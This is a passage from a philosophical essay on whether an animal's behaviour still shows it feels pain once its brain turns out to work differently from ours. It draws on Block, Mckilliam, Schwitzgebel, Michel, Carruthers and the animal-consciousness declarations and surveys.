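His example of a puzzling animal is less extreme than the imagined dog. The animal has the behavioural markers of conscious perception, and masking removes them all together, as it does in people. But researchers then find that its brain has a single mode of processing, whereas people have separate conscious and unconscious modes. The masking results had seemed to show the animal moving between two modes. If it has only one, something else must explain why its abilities come and go together, and the results no longer support the claim that it is conscious. They don't show that it is unconscious either, since its single mode might be conscious.

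### From 95 per cent to 50

Invented numbers can show how much the owner loses. Suppose she gives even odds that the dog is conscious before she watches it. She then sees it yelp, limp and nurse its paw for a week, and judges that it would be 20 times more likely to do all this if it were conscious than if it weren't. The odds become 20 to 1, a probability of 20/21, or about 95 per cent.

She got the figure of 20 from people, who rarely limp for a week unless a foot hurts, so it applies to creatures whose limping comes from a process like hers. The imagined dog's mechanism would make it limp after treading on a thorn whether or not it felt anything, so the limp is equally likely either way. The 20 becomes a 1, the odds return to even, and her estimate falls from 95 per cent to 50.

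Babic and Wilson (2026), in *The Problem of Other AI Minds*, explain why zero would be a mistake. They write about machines, but their reasons apply to any unfamiliar creature. Resemblance to people can support the belief that something has experiences, but a lack of resemblance counts against it only if creatures unlike us can't be conscious, and nobody has shown that. And if the imagined dog does feel its paw, it is conscious, whatever an outsider has concluded from its brain.

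The 50 per cent is only where this owner happened to start. Someone who started at 10 per cent would raise their estimate to about 69 per cent after watching the dog, then lower it back to 10 after hearing from the vet. Once the behaviour no longer counts, the final estimate is the same as the starting one, and there is no agreed way to choose a starting estimate for a creature with an unfamiliar mechanism. Most things in the world, such as stones and kettles, feel nothing, which might be a reason to start low. But stones and kettles also don't behave like dogs, and a sceptic who has set behaviour aside can't say whether that difference matters.

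Undercutting can also be partial. The owner may doubt that the difference the vet found is related to pain. If she thinks there is an even chance that it is, her estimate should be halfway between 95 and 50 per cent, or about 73 per cent. Mckilliam may be right that a profound difference "severs" the link between behaviour and experience, but an owner would seldom be certain that the difference was profound, so she would seldom have to go all the way back to her starting point.

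### What could push the estimate lower

For her confidence to fall below its starting point, the owner would need evidence that the dog has no experiences, not just the loss of evidence that it has them. Suppose the vet identifies the mechanism, and it is four times as likely to occur in a creature without experiences as in one with them. If the owner started at even odds, the odds that the dog has experiences would fall to 1 to 4, a probability of 20 per cent.

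In *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*, Block (2002) imagines a creature that functions as people do, but whose counterpart of pain is physically the same as the state that regulates the pituitary gland in people, which nobody feels. Block adds that this would not prove that the creature feels nothing, because a process might be felt in one setting and unfelt in another. He thinks it would cancel, or at least weaken, the reason for believing that the creature is conscious. It might even count slightly against consciousness, because people don't notice this process in themselves. Similarly, if the single mode of processing in Mckilliam's animal closely matched the unconscious mode in people, that would be some evidence against experience, whereas a mode unlike either of ours would only leave researchers without evidence.

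Block described another example to the physicist Sean Carroll on the podcast *Mindscape*. Programmers write down every string of text that someone could type in an hour-long conversation, along with a sensible reply to each, and a machine looks up the replies. The list would be impossibly long, but the machine would converse as well as a person. Block thinks it plainly would not be conscious, because the programmers thought up all its clever remarks. If the vet found that the imagined dog worked in this way, with a stored movement for every possible series of sights, sounds and smells, the owner should lower her confidence that it is conscious to well below 50 per cent. She should do the same if the dog turned out to be a puppet that somebody was controlling by radio.

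The history of a behaviour can therefore matter as well as its mechanism, which is a large part of why the inference works better for animals than for machines. Babic and Wilson observe that Mill could not have inferred feelings from other people's actions if he had believed that a hidden puppeteer was producing them. Similar behaviour counts as evidence of feelings only if it plausibly has a similar source. Developers train chatbots on enormous amounts of human writing to make them write as people do, and this explains why chatbots sound like people whether or not they feel anything. Animals such as dogs have bodies and brains like ours and, like us, evolved in conditions where being conscious was plausibly useful. Negro and Mudrik also expect analogical abduction to be harder to apply to machines, because machines share no ancestry with us, philosophers disagree more about whether their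 materials could support experience, and a designer may have deliberately built in the abilities that researchers use as markers. Neither pair concludes that machines have no experiences. The imagined dog has an unfamiliar mechanism, as a machine does, but it doesn't share a machine's history unless someone built it to imitate an ordinary dog.

### The harder problem

The "hard problem" in philosophy is to explain why a particular brain process goes with a particular feeling, or with any feeling at all. Block argues that there is a harder problem, about what anybody could know. It arises for people who hold the common beliefs that consciousness is real, not just a name for certain abilities, and that it has a scientific basis, most likely a physical one.

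Block's example is Commander Data, an android from the television series *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. Block stipulates that Data's inner states have all the causes and effects that common sense attributes to ours. The state that plays the role of pain, for example, makes him moan and want it to stop. But these states have no physical properties in common with human ones except those also found in ordinary objects such as toasters. Block accepts that Data's likeness to people is a reason to think him conscious. Finding out what Data is made of cancels that reason, but it doesn't give us good enough reason to believe that he lacks experiences. The problem is harder because nobody can even describe a discovery that would settle it.

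Suppose somebody wired the owner's brain to the imagined dog's and she felt a stabbing pain in its paw. This might be some evidence that the dog was already feeling the pain before they were connected, but her own brain could be supplying something needed for pain that the dog's brain lacked.

Finding laws of experience is similarly difficult. When people judge how intense a sensation is, their judgements rise with the strength of the stimulus raised to some power, which differs from one sense to another. The rule holds for the brightness of a light and even for how full a mouth feels when stuffed with wads of paper. If the imagined dog's reactions to pressure on its paw did not follow the rule, this would count against its being in pain if the rule were a law of experience, but not if it only described how human nerves work. To find out which, researchers would need to test a conscious creature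 with very different nerves, and they could not use the imagined dog without already knowing whether it was conscious.

Block thinks that pain could have two physical bases, one in people and another in the imagined dog, but that nobody could have a good reason to believe it. Scientists accept that water is H<sub>2</sub>O because it explains a great deal, such as why ice floats. The claim that pain is "either this process or that one" would explain nothing that two separate claims couldn't, and scientists usually prefer separate claims in such cases. For example, water forms crystals when it freezes and molten glass hardens without forming any, so they treat these as two processes instead of redefining freezing to cover both. But they can't settle whether the dog is in pain by choosing a definition, because if its state hurts, it is suffering whatever they call that state.

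In the interview with Carroll, Block said that anyone who wonders whether an alien creature is conscious has to extrapolate from people. They can start from the computations that human brains perform (the role) or from whatever does the computing (the realizer), such as the mixture of electrical and chemical signals in nerve cells. Block knows of no reason to favour either, so he gives each a 50 per cent chance of being what matters.

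This doesn't quite mean that the imagined dog has a 50 per cent chance of being conscious. If experience goes with the role, the dog has experiences, but only if its mechanism performs the relevant computations and doesn't just end in the same movements. A lookup table would fail that condition. If experience goes with the realizer, the dog probably has none, though its own realizer might happen to be another that works. The first consideration lowers the estimate and the second raises it, and nobody knows by how much. (Block's figure also matches the owner's only by accident, since hers came from an invented starting point.)

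### One kind of similarity or two

In *Two Dimensionalism about Other Minds*, Schwitzgebel (2025) traces the dispute about the imagined dog to an ambiguity in Mill. Mill infers that an unseen feeling comes between another person's injury and their cry. He first suggests that he may assume this feeling because "no other force need be supposed", but later he relies on the close resemblance between other people's bodies and his own.

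Schwitzgebel calls the first of these approaches one-dimensional. On this view, we are justified in believing that a creature has experiences if its states have the right causes and effects. On a two-dimensional view, which he attributes to Block, the creature must also be physically like us, and we should be in doubt when it is similar to us in only one of these ways. An owner who takes the one-dimensional view can go on believing that the imagined dog's paw hurts. On the two-dimensional view, she should suspend judgement rather than conclude that the dog feels nothing. The actual dog is similar to her in both ways, so on either view she can believe that its paw hurts.

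Some cases suggest that physical similarity matters more than behaviour. The philosopher Brian McLaughlin, whose objections Block discusses, points to a paralysed person with Alzheimer's disease, who can do very little of what healthy adults do. Hardly anyone doubts that such a person has sensations, because their nervous system is still human. People are also confident that babies are conscious, but few would be confident that a robot was conscious if it did everything a baby does. McLaughlin concludes that behaviour is evidence of experience only because it is evidence that a creature is like us inside. Once we know that Data is not like us inside, he argues, we should conclude that Data is not conscious.

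His cases do count against a strict two-dimensional view, because the paralysed patient seems to need only one kind of similarity. But they don't justify his conclusion about Data. They show that the right sort of brain can make up for missing behaviour, but leave open whether the right behaviour can make up for a missing brain. Block replies that when two creatures behave alike, the common cause might be experience itself, with a different physical basis in each. Physical similarity isn't always enough either. Schwitzgebel mentions brain organoids, which are lab-grown clusters of tens of millions of human brain cells. They are made of the right material, but they do almost nothing that a person does, and it is unclear whether even a large one would feel anything.

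### The case for trusting the behaviour

Functionalists think the owner needn't worry about the vet's report, as long as the dog's inner states are organised in the right way. Their best comparison is with arithmetic. An electronic calculator and a machine made of gears and pulleys can both add, because adding is defined by what a machine does. If pain is like this, then a state that warns a dog of damage, makes it protect its paw and gives it a strong wish for relief is pain, and asking whether it "really" hurts is like asking whether the gears really add. This view also explains why pain has the effects it does, because having those effects is part of what pain is.

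In the interview with Carroll, Block replies that many processes aren't like adding. A computer can carry out the computations that describe water freezing without anything in it becoming cold or hard. So the owner needs to know whether pain is more like adding or freezing, and Block thinks nobody knows.

David Chalmers argues that a deeply different brain need not cancel the evidence of behaviour. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace your brain cells one at a time with silicon chips, each of which does exactly the job of the cell it replaces. You would behave normally throughout and never report any change. If your feelings were fading, you would have to be completely mistaken about your own pain while thinking clearly about everything else. It seems more plausible that your feelings would remain, which would mean that someone with a silicon brain can feel pain.

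*Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* (2025), also by Schwitzgebel, gives two reasons for doubting this. Such chips are probably impossible, because brain cells depend on details of their chemistry, such as the way nitric oxide spreads between them. And if the chips did work, they would send the same signals as before to whatever part of the brain monitors experience, so you would believe that your experience hadn't changed even if it had. The second reason is good, though it would still be somewhat strange for somebody to be so wrong about their own pain. The replacement argument supports consciousness in the imagined dog only if the parts of its brain do the same jobs as the parts of an ordinary dog's brain, so it doesn't cover a dog that limps for entirely different internal reasons.

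Tye would put the burden of proof on the doubter. In his 2017 book he relies on Isaac Newton's rule that we should assign the same causes to the same natural effects as far as possible. The owner knows that pain makes her limp, so she may presume that it makes the dog limp until she has a reason to think otherwise. The discovery that the dog's brain is different isn't obviously such a reason, because her neighbour's brain differs from hers too, and the vet hasn't shown that the difference in the dog's brain has anything to do with pain.

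This rule is sensible for an owner who does not know what is inside her dog, but it helps less once she does. Block asks us to imagine two computers that perform the same calculations, one using electricity and the other using moving water. The water causes the second computer's results, but it would be silly to infer that the first must contain water too. Newton applied the rule to breathing in people and animals, and he was right that the cause is the same. He also applied it to the light of a kitchen fire and the light of the sun. We now know that the fire burns fuel and the sun runs on nuclear fusion, but both shine because they are hot. Whether two effects have the same cause can therefore depend on how closely one looks, and the owner and the vet might disagree about that.

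*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) argues from consistency that if something performs exactly like a conscious being on every empirical measure, it is incoherent to treat the two differently on the basis of that performance. This seems right, but it doesn't apply to the owner. She is treating the dogs differently because of what the vet found, which is also an empirical measure, rather than how they perform. The paper also concedes that, for someone who already believes consciousness requires particular biological properties, consciousness might not be the best explanation of a perfect performance.

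The most interesting argument on this side is one that Schwitzgebel favours and developed with Jeremy Pober. They imagine a universe with at least a thousand species, made of all sorts of materials, that plan for the future, use language and cooperate on projects lasting for years. If humans alone were conscious, we would be suspiciously special, as we would be if we lived at the exact centre of the universe. Schwitzgebel and Pober therefore call this a Copernican argument. If visitors with a device that detects consciousness tested species after species and all failed until humans passed, the visitors would be astonished. Without evidence that we are so extraordinary, we should expect most of the other species to be conscious as well.

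This argument supports a higher starting estimate for creatures with unfamiliar brains, so the owner's estimate would fall less. It does not claim that consciousness is needed to explain what the aliens do. But the comparison with the centre of the universe has a weakness. Astronomers anywhere could ask where the centre was, whereas only a conscious creature can notice that it is conscious. If just one species in a thousand had experiences, only its members could be surprised at being conscious, and they would always find that they were.

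The argument also applies less well to dogs than to aliens, because *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* is about species with language and long-term plans, and dogs have neither. Somebody could extend it by imagining a thousand planets with animals that nurse their wounds, and asking why only those on Earth should feel pain. This extension has some force, but nursing a wound is much simpler than building a city, so it is easier to believe that a creature could do it without feeling anything.

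### Does the job of pain require hurting?

Mckilliam has a general reply to anyone who infers experience from behaviour whatever the mechanism. He agrees that we can sometimes learn about a thing just from knowing what job it does. Suppose all you know about wampum is that Indigenous peoples in North America used strings of it as money. You can infer that wampum lasts a long time and was hard to get except by trading, because nothing perishable or plentiful would work as money. You can't infer its colour, because money can be any colour. Likewise, the owner can infer that the imagined dog's state hurts, but only if nothing could do the job of pain without hurting.

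He considers two ways of showing this and thinks neither is promising. One is to show that it follows from the meaning of the words, as "bachelors are unmarried" follows from the meaning of "bachelor". But many philosophers think they can coherently imagine a zombie, a being physically and functionally just like a person but with no experiences. Such a being may be impossible, but if the idea of it makes sense, the meaning of the words doesn't rule it out.

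The other way is to examine creatures that do what we do by very different means, and check whether all of them have experiences. But researchers could infer experience in those creatures only if they already knew that doing what we do requires it. Block's harder problem and the extrapolator's circle are much the same difficulty.

This reply is stronger against Tye than against functionalism. Tye needs the hurting to explain the limp, and the vet has described a mechanism that explains the limp without it. A functionalist doesn't treat the hurting as an extra cause, and so could accept everything the vet found. If functionalism is true, and the imagined dog's states are organised in the right way, then its paw hurts, and an owner who decided otherwise would be leaving an animal in pain. Mckilliam's argument leaves open whether functionalism is true. He has shown only that the owner can't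 learn that it is true by watching her dog limp, because the dog would limp in the same way if it were false.

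## Which differences between brains matter

The owner's brain differs from her neighbour's in many ways, but she doesn't doubt that the neighbour gets headaches. The vet's report should change her mind about whether the dog's paw hurts only if it describes a difference that matters to pain, so she needs a way to tell which differences do.

### Four levels of likeness

An abacus and an electronic calculator both add, but by different processes. Talking to Carroll, Block agreed that a difference of this kind might matter to consciousness, but that it wouldn't matter whether an abacus was wood or iron. Brains can also be alike or different at several levels:

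- Material is what the brain consists of, such as carbon compounds and particular charged atoms.
- Cell-level mechanism is how its cells work, for example how one neuron passes a signal to another.
- Overall architecture is how the brain divides its work among systems and how information travels between them.
- Input and output are only what goes in and what comes out, such as a thorn and a limp.

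We imagined a dog that matches an ordinary dog in input and output, but it might differ at any of the other levels. Two people can therefore accept the same report from the vet and still disagree about whether the dog's mechanism is deeply different.

A few researchers think that having the right inputs and outputs might be enough for consciousness. Mckilliam cites Adrien Doerig and colleagues, who suggested in 2019 that a network might be conscious if it turned the same inputs into the same outputs as a conscious creature, even if its signals only travelled forwards. Hardly anyone takes the opposite view, that every physical detail matters. Block imagined aliens much smaller than elementary particles, who build spacecraft that behave just like the particles in ordinary matter. A traveller in their part of the universe comes to be made largely of these spacecraft. Block thinks the traveller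 would go on having experiences, because the traveller's physiology would not have changed.

In his 2020 review of *Blockheads! Essays on Ned Block's Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness* (2019), the philosopher Ian Phillips asks why physiology should be the level that counts. Block can point out that we have both brains and experiences, but we also consist of particles and process information. Phillips suggests that, other things being equal, we should prefer the most general theory that fits the data, which would be a theory about information processing. But the data come from people, in whom all these levels occur together. A more general theory covers more creatures, but nobody can check whether it is right about the additional ones.

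### What cells might contribute

Block's own candidate for a difference that matters is electrochemical signalling. Signals are electrical inside a neuron, but at most junctions between neurons they trigger the release of a chemical, which crosses the gap and sets off an electrical signal in the next cell. Block told Carroll that it is something of a mystery why this method has done so well when it is more roundabout than direct electrical transmission, and speculated that it may have led to consciousness.

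Block's evidence comes from comb jellies, which at one stage of their lives have an almost entirely electrical nervous system. He calls them an evolutionary dead end, whereas animals with electrochemical nervous systems became far more complex. A listener objected on the podcast's website that comb jellies evolved very long ago and still exist, so they haven't failed. If electrochemical signalling did make complex animals possible, it may have done so by letting brains compute better. In that case, experience could depend on the computing, which a different kind of cell might do just as well.

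Block also thinks some simple animals may have experiences without much ability to think. SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), a blog post about Block's paper *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?*, replies that neuroscientists study computation even in ants' brains. If ants have experiences, the type of computation their brains perform could still be the reason.

Another candidate is the brain's electrical rhythms, which arise as charged atoms move back and forth across the membranes of brain cells and can be detected from outside the skull. Godfrey-Smith (2026) explains that these rhythms and the signals neurons send affect each other but are partly distinct. He considers whether the rhythms matter to consciousness, but warns that this part of neuroscience is very controversial. In an earlier paper, Godfrey-Smith (2023) held that many animals, including flies,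 have the biological properties he thinks important, so a real dog would easily qualify.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, argues that only living things can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. His main point is that what a living thing is can't be cleanly separated from what it does. A living cell continually rebuilds its own parts and the boundary around them, whereas a car factory doesn't make itself. Some neurons seem to fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging chemicals, so their signalling is hard to separate from what they do to stay alive. Seth allows that life need not depend on carbon, although Block takes him to be saying that the material matters.

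Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, ask how anyone could test such views. A patient with silicon chips like those in Chalmers's thought experiment would describe the same experiences as before in every test, so no evidence could ever show that the experiences had gone. But if a biological feature changes how the brain processes information, researchers can check whether experience disappears when the feature does. They accept that the untestable view could still be true, so some differences between the owner's brain and her dog's might matter even though nobody could ever show it.

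### Three mousetraps

Mckilliam looks for a kind of similarity between brains that doesn't require them to be made of the same material. Psychologists often describe the mind with diagrams of boxes and arrows. According to a test he borrows from the philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver, such a diagram describes a system's mechanism only if its parts correspond, at least roughly, to real parts and activities of the system.

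Mckilliam uses mousetraps as his examples. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, Block and Jerry Fodor had already used them in 1972 as an example of things that do the same job in different ways. In Mckilliam's model, a mousetrap has a detector, which registers the mouse, and a detainer, which then holds it. In a snap trap, the detector is a delicately weighted trigger and the detainer is a sprung bar. He saw another kind while living in a tent during a mouse plague. A fellow camper skewered an empty beer can on a stick, covered it in peanut butter and balanced it over a bucket. Mice that crawled onto the can made it spin and fell in, and by morning there were 18 in the bucket. Here the can is the detector and the bucket is the detainer.

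Both traps pass the test, although they have almost no parts in common. A glue trap attracts mice with a meaty smell and holds them with glue. It arguably fails the test, even though it catches mice, because no part of it is usefully described as a detector.

For pain, the model might include one component that registers damage, another that gives the damage priority over other concerns, and a third that passes the information on to memory and planning. If the vet can find parts of the dog's brain that do these jobs, the dog passes the test, however unusual those parts look. Some functionalists consider this check unnecessary, because they think a creature has these states if assuming so helps us predict and control its behaviour. Mckilliam thinks the vet should check, but he regards the test as only a minimum.

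However, the result depends on how detailed the model is. If someone described a mousetrap as a lure and a detainer, the glue trap would pass, and so would the bucket trap with its peanut butter. A vague model of pain would likewise make it easier for a dog to pass, so owners and sceptics can each choose the model that gives the result they want.

Shevlin (2021), in *Non-human consciousness and the specificity problem*, explains why this affects most scientific theories of consciousness. Researchers developed them to describe people, and no other creature is likely to have exactly the human architecture. SelfAwarePatterns' *The specificity problem* (2022) asks how simple a global workspace could be, and whether it would have to include planning, self-awareness or memory for particular events. Requiring everything that people have would exclude dogs and babies, but if a signal only has to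 reach several places, then a burglar alarm that rings a bell, lights a lamp and dials a telephone would count as having a workspace.

Shevlin recommends a modified version of Birch's proposal to look for a cluster of abilities linked to consciousness. Researchers would use theories of consciousness to decide what to look for in animals, then use the results to decide how detailed the theories should be. This gives the owner a good reason not to assume from the start that a dog's brain must match a description of a human brain, though it doesn't tell her how much similarity is enough.

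### Letting the abilities choose the level

Mckilliam suggests a more definite way to choose the level. In people, several abilities seem to depend on conscious perception, and masking an image weakens them together. Researchers can ask which kind of model best explains why they weaken together.

Suppose a model of the brain's architecture best explains why several abilities fail together when an image is masked. In this model, the image never reaches the workspace, so the systems that rely on the workspace can't use it. Details about cells would add nothing to the explanation, and a dog's owner would have a reason to disregard them in her dog. But if the abilities failed together whenever the brain's electrical rhythms changed in a certain way, and a model without the rhythms could not predict this, she would have a reason to find out whether her dog's brain had the same rhythms.

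The advantage of this method is that the models have to explain only the abilities, not why any brain process feels like something. Mckilliam thinks it is an open question which kind of model will do best. He adds that more detailed models may explain more of the abilities simply because they are more detailed, which would bring back the problem of deciding how much detail to require.

A more serious worry is that the best explanation of the abilities might leave out whatever is responsible for the feeling. In people, broadcasting always happens in living cells with electrochemical signals. If the abilities depended only on the broadcasting, but the feeling also depended on the cells, Mckilliam's method would still lead us to select the broadcasting. So his method gives the owner a principled reason to favour one level, but it can't establish that this level determines whether an animal feels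 pain.

### Headless frogs and corkscrews

Michel argues in *Fish and Microchips* that no rule for deciding which differences matter could have independent support. He discusses the dispute over fish pain, in which one side holds that pain requires a neocortex and the other replies that fish might produce pain in a different way. Michel thinks neither side can convince the other, because accepting the reply makes it very hard to limit how different a system can be and still feel pain.

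He illustrates this with nineteenth-century experiments on decapitated frogs. When an experimenter put a drop of acid on a headless frog's thigh, the frog tried to rub it off with the foot on that side. If the experimenter cut off that foot, the frog tried with the stump, seemed to hesitate, and then used its other foot. Some physiologists concluded that the spinal cord could be conscious. Others answered that consciousness requires a brain, but someone who thinks the frog felt pain could reply that its spinal cord produced pain in its own way. One could say the same of a paramecium, a single-celled organism that backs away from acid.

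People who think that fish feel pain therefore need a rule that includes fish but leaves out headless frogs. Michel argues that they can't find one:

1. The rule has to name something that consciousness requires, such as a brain.
2. To test whether consciousness requires a brain, researchers have to find out whether every conscious creature has one.
3. To do that, they have to know which creatures are conscious.
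4. But that is what they wanted the rule to tell them.
5. So they cannot justify the rule without arguing in a circle.

The same circularity threatens a well-known argument for multiple realization. In 1967 the philosopher Hilary Putnam observed that mammals, birds, reptiles and octopuses seem to feel pain, though their brains are very different. He thought it very unlikely that pain was the same physical state in all of them. The argument is good if octopuses feel pain, but sceptics about octopus pain don't accept that they do.

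A waiter's corkscrew and one with wings work differently, but anyone can see that both remove corks, which is all it takes to be a corkscrew. Temperature is a harder case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it depends on the motion of molecules in both gases and solids, though in slightly different ways, and even a vacuum, which has no molecules, can have a temperature. But physicists can measure temperature without first deciding what it consists of, and nobody has an instrument that does this for pain. Michel accepts that a good functional definition of pain would change the situation. The definition would have to distinguish pain from an unconscious response to damage, and researchers could then look for the right function in fish and in headless frogs.

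Michel is right that a survey of species could not prove such a rule, but the owner doesn't need proof. People sometimes process things consciously and sometimes unconsciously, and they can usually say which. This gives researchers some evidence about what consciousness requires in humans, which they can cautiously extend to other species. A headless frog has lost nearly everything that seems to matter to pain in people, which is a reason to doubt that it feels the acid. The frog might still be an exception, and the reason for doubt is weaker for an animal that has only some of what people have.

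### Four imagined dogs

The imagined dog's brain could differ from a human brain in several very different ways. Suppose the vet finds all the circuits associated with pain in people, with the usual cells and architecture, but in unusual places, with the counterpart of the insular cortex at the back of the head. This dog passes the mousetrap test, and it is hard to see why the location of the circuits should matter unless it changed how they affected one another. Bird brains are a real but less clear-cut example of this kind of difference.

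The next dog, like the animal in Mckilliam's example, processes everything in a single mode. If a model of the human mind has to include separate conscious and unconscious modes, the dog fails the test. But it isn't obvious why a creature would need unconscious processes to have conscious ones. The vet would have to say what the single mode is like. It might resemble human conscious processing so closely that the dog is aware of things people do without noticing, such as keeping their balance.

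Another dog's movements all come from Block's giant lookup table, in which the entry for a thorn in the paw is a yelp and a limp. Nothing in the dog weighs the injury against other concerns or works out how to protect the leg. A listener to Carroll's podcast defended such machines on the grounds that a large enough table could replace any computer with a limited memory. The table could produce the same outputs, but it can still differ from the computer in the way that matters, because a table that lists 12 beside "7 + 5" doesn't add the numbers.

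The last dog is a puppet. A person at a control desk watches through its eyes and makes it limp by radio. The operator is conscious but feels no pain in the paw, and nothing in the puppet does the job of pain. Control from outside the body doesn't by itself rule out pain, however. Block also imagined a future in which people have their brains taken out for cleaning and go on controlling their bodies by radio. If the dog's own brain were in a tank at the vet's surgery, receiving signals from the paw and sending back signals that made the dog limp, there would be every reason to think the dog was in pain.

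Theories of consciousness disagree about why these dogs would or wouldn't feel anything. Global workspace theory ties consciousness to broadcasting information across the brain, and recurrent processing theory ties it to feedback loops in the sensory areas. Integrated information theory holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. On this theory, consciousness depends on physical causes rather than computations, so a computer could perfectly simulate a dog's brain and have almost no consciousness. Seth's biological naturalism restricts consciousness to living things. Block takes seriously the view that experience also depends on biological mechanisms underlying the brain's computations, possibly including electrochemical signalling.

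The table shows what each theory implies about whether the dog could feel pain. The puppet is the version that has no working brain of its own and is operated by a person at the control desk.

| Theory | Same circuits in different places | One mode of processing | Lookup table | Puppet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | Yes, if they still broadcast | Only if the single mode broadcasts | No, it has no workspace | No, the only workspace is the operator's |
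| Recurrent processing | Yes, if the feedback loops remain | Only if the single mode has the right loops | No, it has no sensory feedback loops | No, the only such loops are the operator's |
| Integrated information | Yes, if the parts affect one another as before | Depends on how unified the system is | Little or no consciousness | Little or no consciousness in the controls |
| Biological naturalism | Probably, since the brain is alive | Possibly, but being alive may not be enough | No, if the table is not alive | No, even if the body is living tissue |
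| Electrochemical mechanism | Probably, since the cells work as usual | Possibly, if its cells work like ours | No | No |

The theories largely agree about three of the dogs. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the theories all start from the same evidence about people. Still, the owner can stop inferring experience from the lookup-table dog's behaviour without first choosing a theory. For the dog with one mode of processing, every theory needs more information from the vet, so the owner can't yet tell whether that difference matters.

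The theories would disagree much more about a dog whose brain had the usual architecture but was made of silicon. Biological naturalism would rule out its pain unless the silicon were somehow alive. Under integrated information theory, the answer would depend on how the chips affected one another. Even global workspace theory gives no single answer because, as Mckilliam points out, it doesn't specify whether consciousness is tied to broadcasting in general or to the way human neurons do it.

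### Could there be no answer?

Carruthers thinks the question of whether animals are conscious has no answer. In The Brains Blog's *4. The Negative Semantic Argument* (2020), he accepts global workspace theory and argues that a state either feels like something or does not. A half-awake person's experience may be faint and confused, but it is definitely an experience. In people, broadcasting is also all or nothing, because brain activity spreads widely only if it passes a threshold.

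The systems that would receive a broadcast in other animals' brains resemble ours to varying degrees. Carruthers argues that nothing in our idea of experience determines how much similarity is enough. If people agreed on a boundary, they would be choosing it rather than discovering it. He draws the same conclusion about human infants and some adults with brain damage.

Carruthers gives a further argument in The Brains Blog's *5. The Positive Semantic Argument*. Someone moving to a new city visits an area and exclaims, "This is the sort of neighborhood where we should live!" They may be unable to say what sort it is, but they can find out whether another area is of the same sort by visiting it and seeing whether they react in the same way. The owner attends to her own pain and wonders whether the dog has a state like this. To find out, she would similarly have to bring her way of judging into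 the dog's mind. But a dog that could think about its own states as she does would no longer have a dog's mind, so Carruthers concludes that her question has no answer.

He doesn't think she is missing anything, because once scientists know how the dog's states work and how they resemble hers, there is no further fact to discover. In the comments, Eric Thomson objected that a complete theory should tell us whether a creature such as a cat has experiences. Carruthers replied that a theory's failure to do so counts against it only if experience is something beyond what scientists can describe from outside. Thomson answered that the failure counts against the theory as long as experiences are real.

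In *Why We Must Care About Animal Consciousness*, Barcellos traces the conclusion to global workspace theory together with a view about the special concepts people use to think about their own experiences. Anyone who rejects either one can avoid the conclusion. *The global workspace theory, the phenomenal concept strategy* (2020) objects that the same argument would leave no facts about consciousness in people either.

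Birch's reply in *Global workspace theory and animal consciousness* is useful because it is compatible with global workspace theory. Our ordinary idea of experience implies that it doesn't come in degrees and that there is always a fact about whether a creature has it. Carruthers thinks no future science could overturn the first implication but gives up the second, and Birch sees no good reason to treat them differently. He adds that consciousness may depend on a core broadcasting mechanism that a brain either has or lacks. The systems that receive the broadcast could then vary between species without making it unclear whether a dog is conscious.

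Researchers could look for such a mechanism in dogs by checking whether brain activity also spreads suddenly once a signal passes a threshold. Carruthers would answer that the systems receiving the signal would still differ from ours. But some people with extensive prefrontal damage have lost much of their ability to plan and still say that injuries hurt, so pain doesn't seem to require every system in a healthy human brain.

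## How to treat dogs while doubt remains

An owner whose dog has a thorn in its paw has to act long before anyone agrees on which differences between brains matter for consciousness. So do vets choosing a dose of painkiller and governments writing animal welfare laws. They all need some idea of how much doubt is reasonable and what to do despite it.

### What scientists have declared

Birch observes that people don't seriously doubt that their pets are sentient, even when the pet is a tarantula. Scientists have been more cautious, but groups of them have twice issued public statements about which animals are conscious.

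The neuroscientist Philip Low wrote *The Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness* (2012), which participants at a memorial conference for Francis Crick signed. It states that all mammals and birds, and many other creatures including octopuses, have the "neurological substrates" that generate consciousness. It adds that an animal without a neocortex could probably still have emotional experiences, because the brain systems most involved in emotion lie beneath the cortex and are homologous in many species.

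This wording implies that scientists knew which parts of the brain produce consciousness, but they didn't. Christof Koch, who helped edit the declaration, had bet David Chalmers a case of wine that researchers would find those parts within 25 years, and he lost the bet in 2023. In *What is it like to be a crab?*, the philosopher Kristin Andrews therefore treats the declaration as a list of markers of consciousness, such as shared brain circuits and similar reactions to hallucinogens.

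Andrews, Birch and the philosopher Jeff Sebo organised *The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* (2024). Its signatories hold that science strongly supports the view that birds and non-human mammals are conscious. They also see "a realistic possibility" of consciousness in all other vertebrates and many invertebrates, including octopuses, crabs and insects. They consider it irresponsible to ignore such a possibility in decisions that affect the animal. The first 40 signatories included Koch, Chalmers, Seth and Robyn Crook. The organisers then invited anyone with relevant expertise to sign, and nearly 600 people had signed by May 2026, according to The Debrief.

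Dogs are in the group with the strongest support. But a list of signatures is limited evidence, because it doesn't show how many people disagree. The Transmitter's *Premature declarations on animal consciousness hinder progress* questions the organisers' claim of "wide agreement", since well-known sceptics such as LeDoux doubt the case even for rodents. It also objects that the organisers' evidence concerns learning, memory and other flexible behaviour, some of which people with blindsight can manage without conscious experience. This objection matters less for dogs than for insects, because the case for dogs also draws on close ancestry and similar brains.

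### What surveys can add

Zipple, Hazelwood and colleagues (2024), in *Animal emotions and consciousness*, surveyed 100 people who study animal behaviour, 45 of them graduate students. Of the respondents, 89 per cent attributed emotions to most or all mammals other than primates, and 73 per cent attributed consciousness to them. Neither figure quite measures how many respondents believe that dogs can feel. The survey defined consciousness as an animal's awareness of its own existence, which a dog may not need in order to feel a thorn. It let respondents define emotion themselves, and only 56 per cent of the definitions mentioned feelings or anything else about the mind.

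The sample wasn't random either. Zipple and colleagues recruited people through university departments and Twitter, so those with a strong interest in animal emotions were probably more likely to reply. Some respondents also admitted being swayed by irrelevant things that would favour dogs. A quarter said domestication had influenced their answers, although only 6 per cent thought it at all necessary for having emotions. About half said facial expressions had, although 91 per cent thought these unnecessary.

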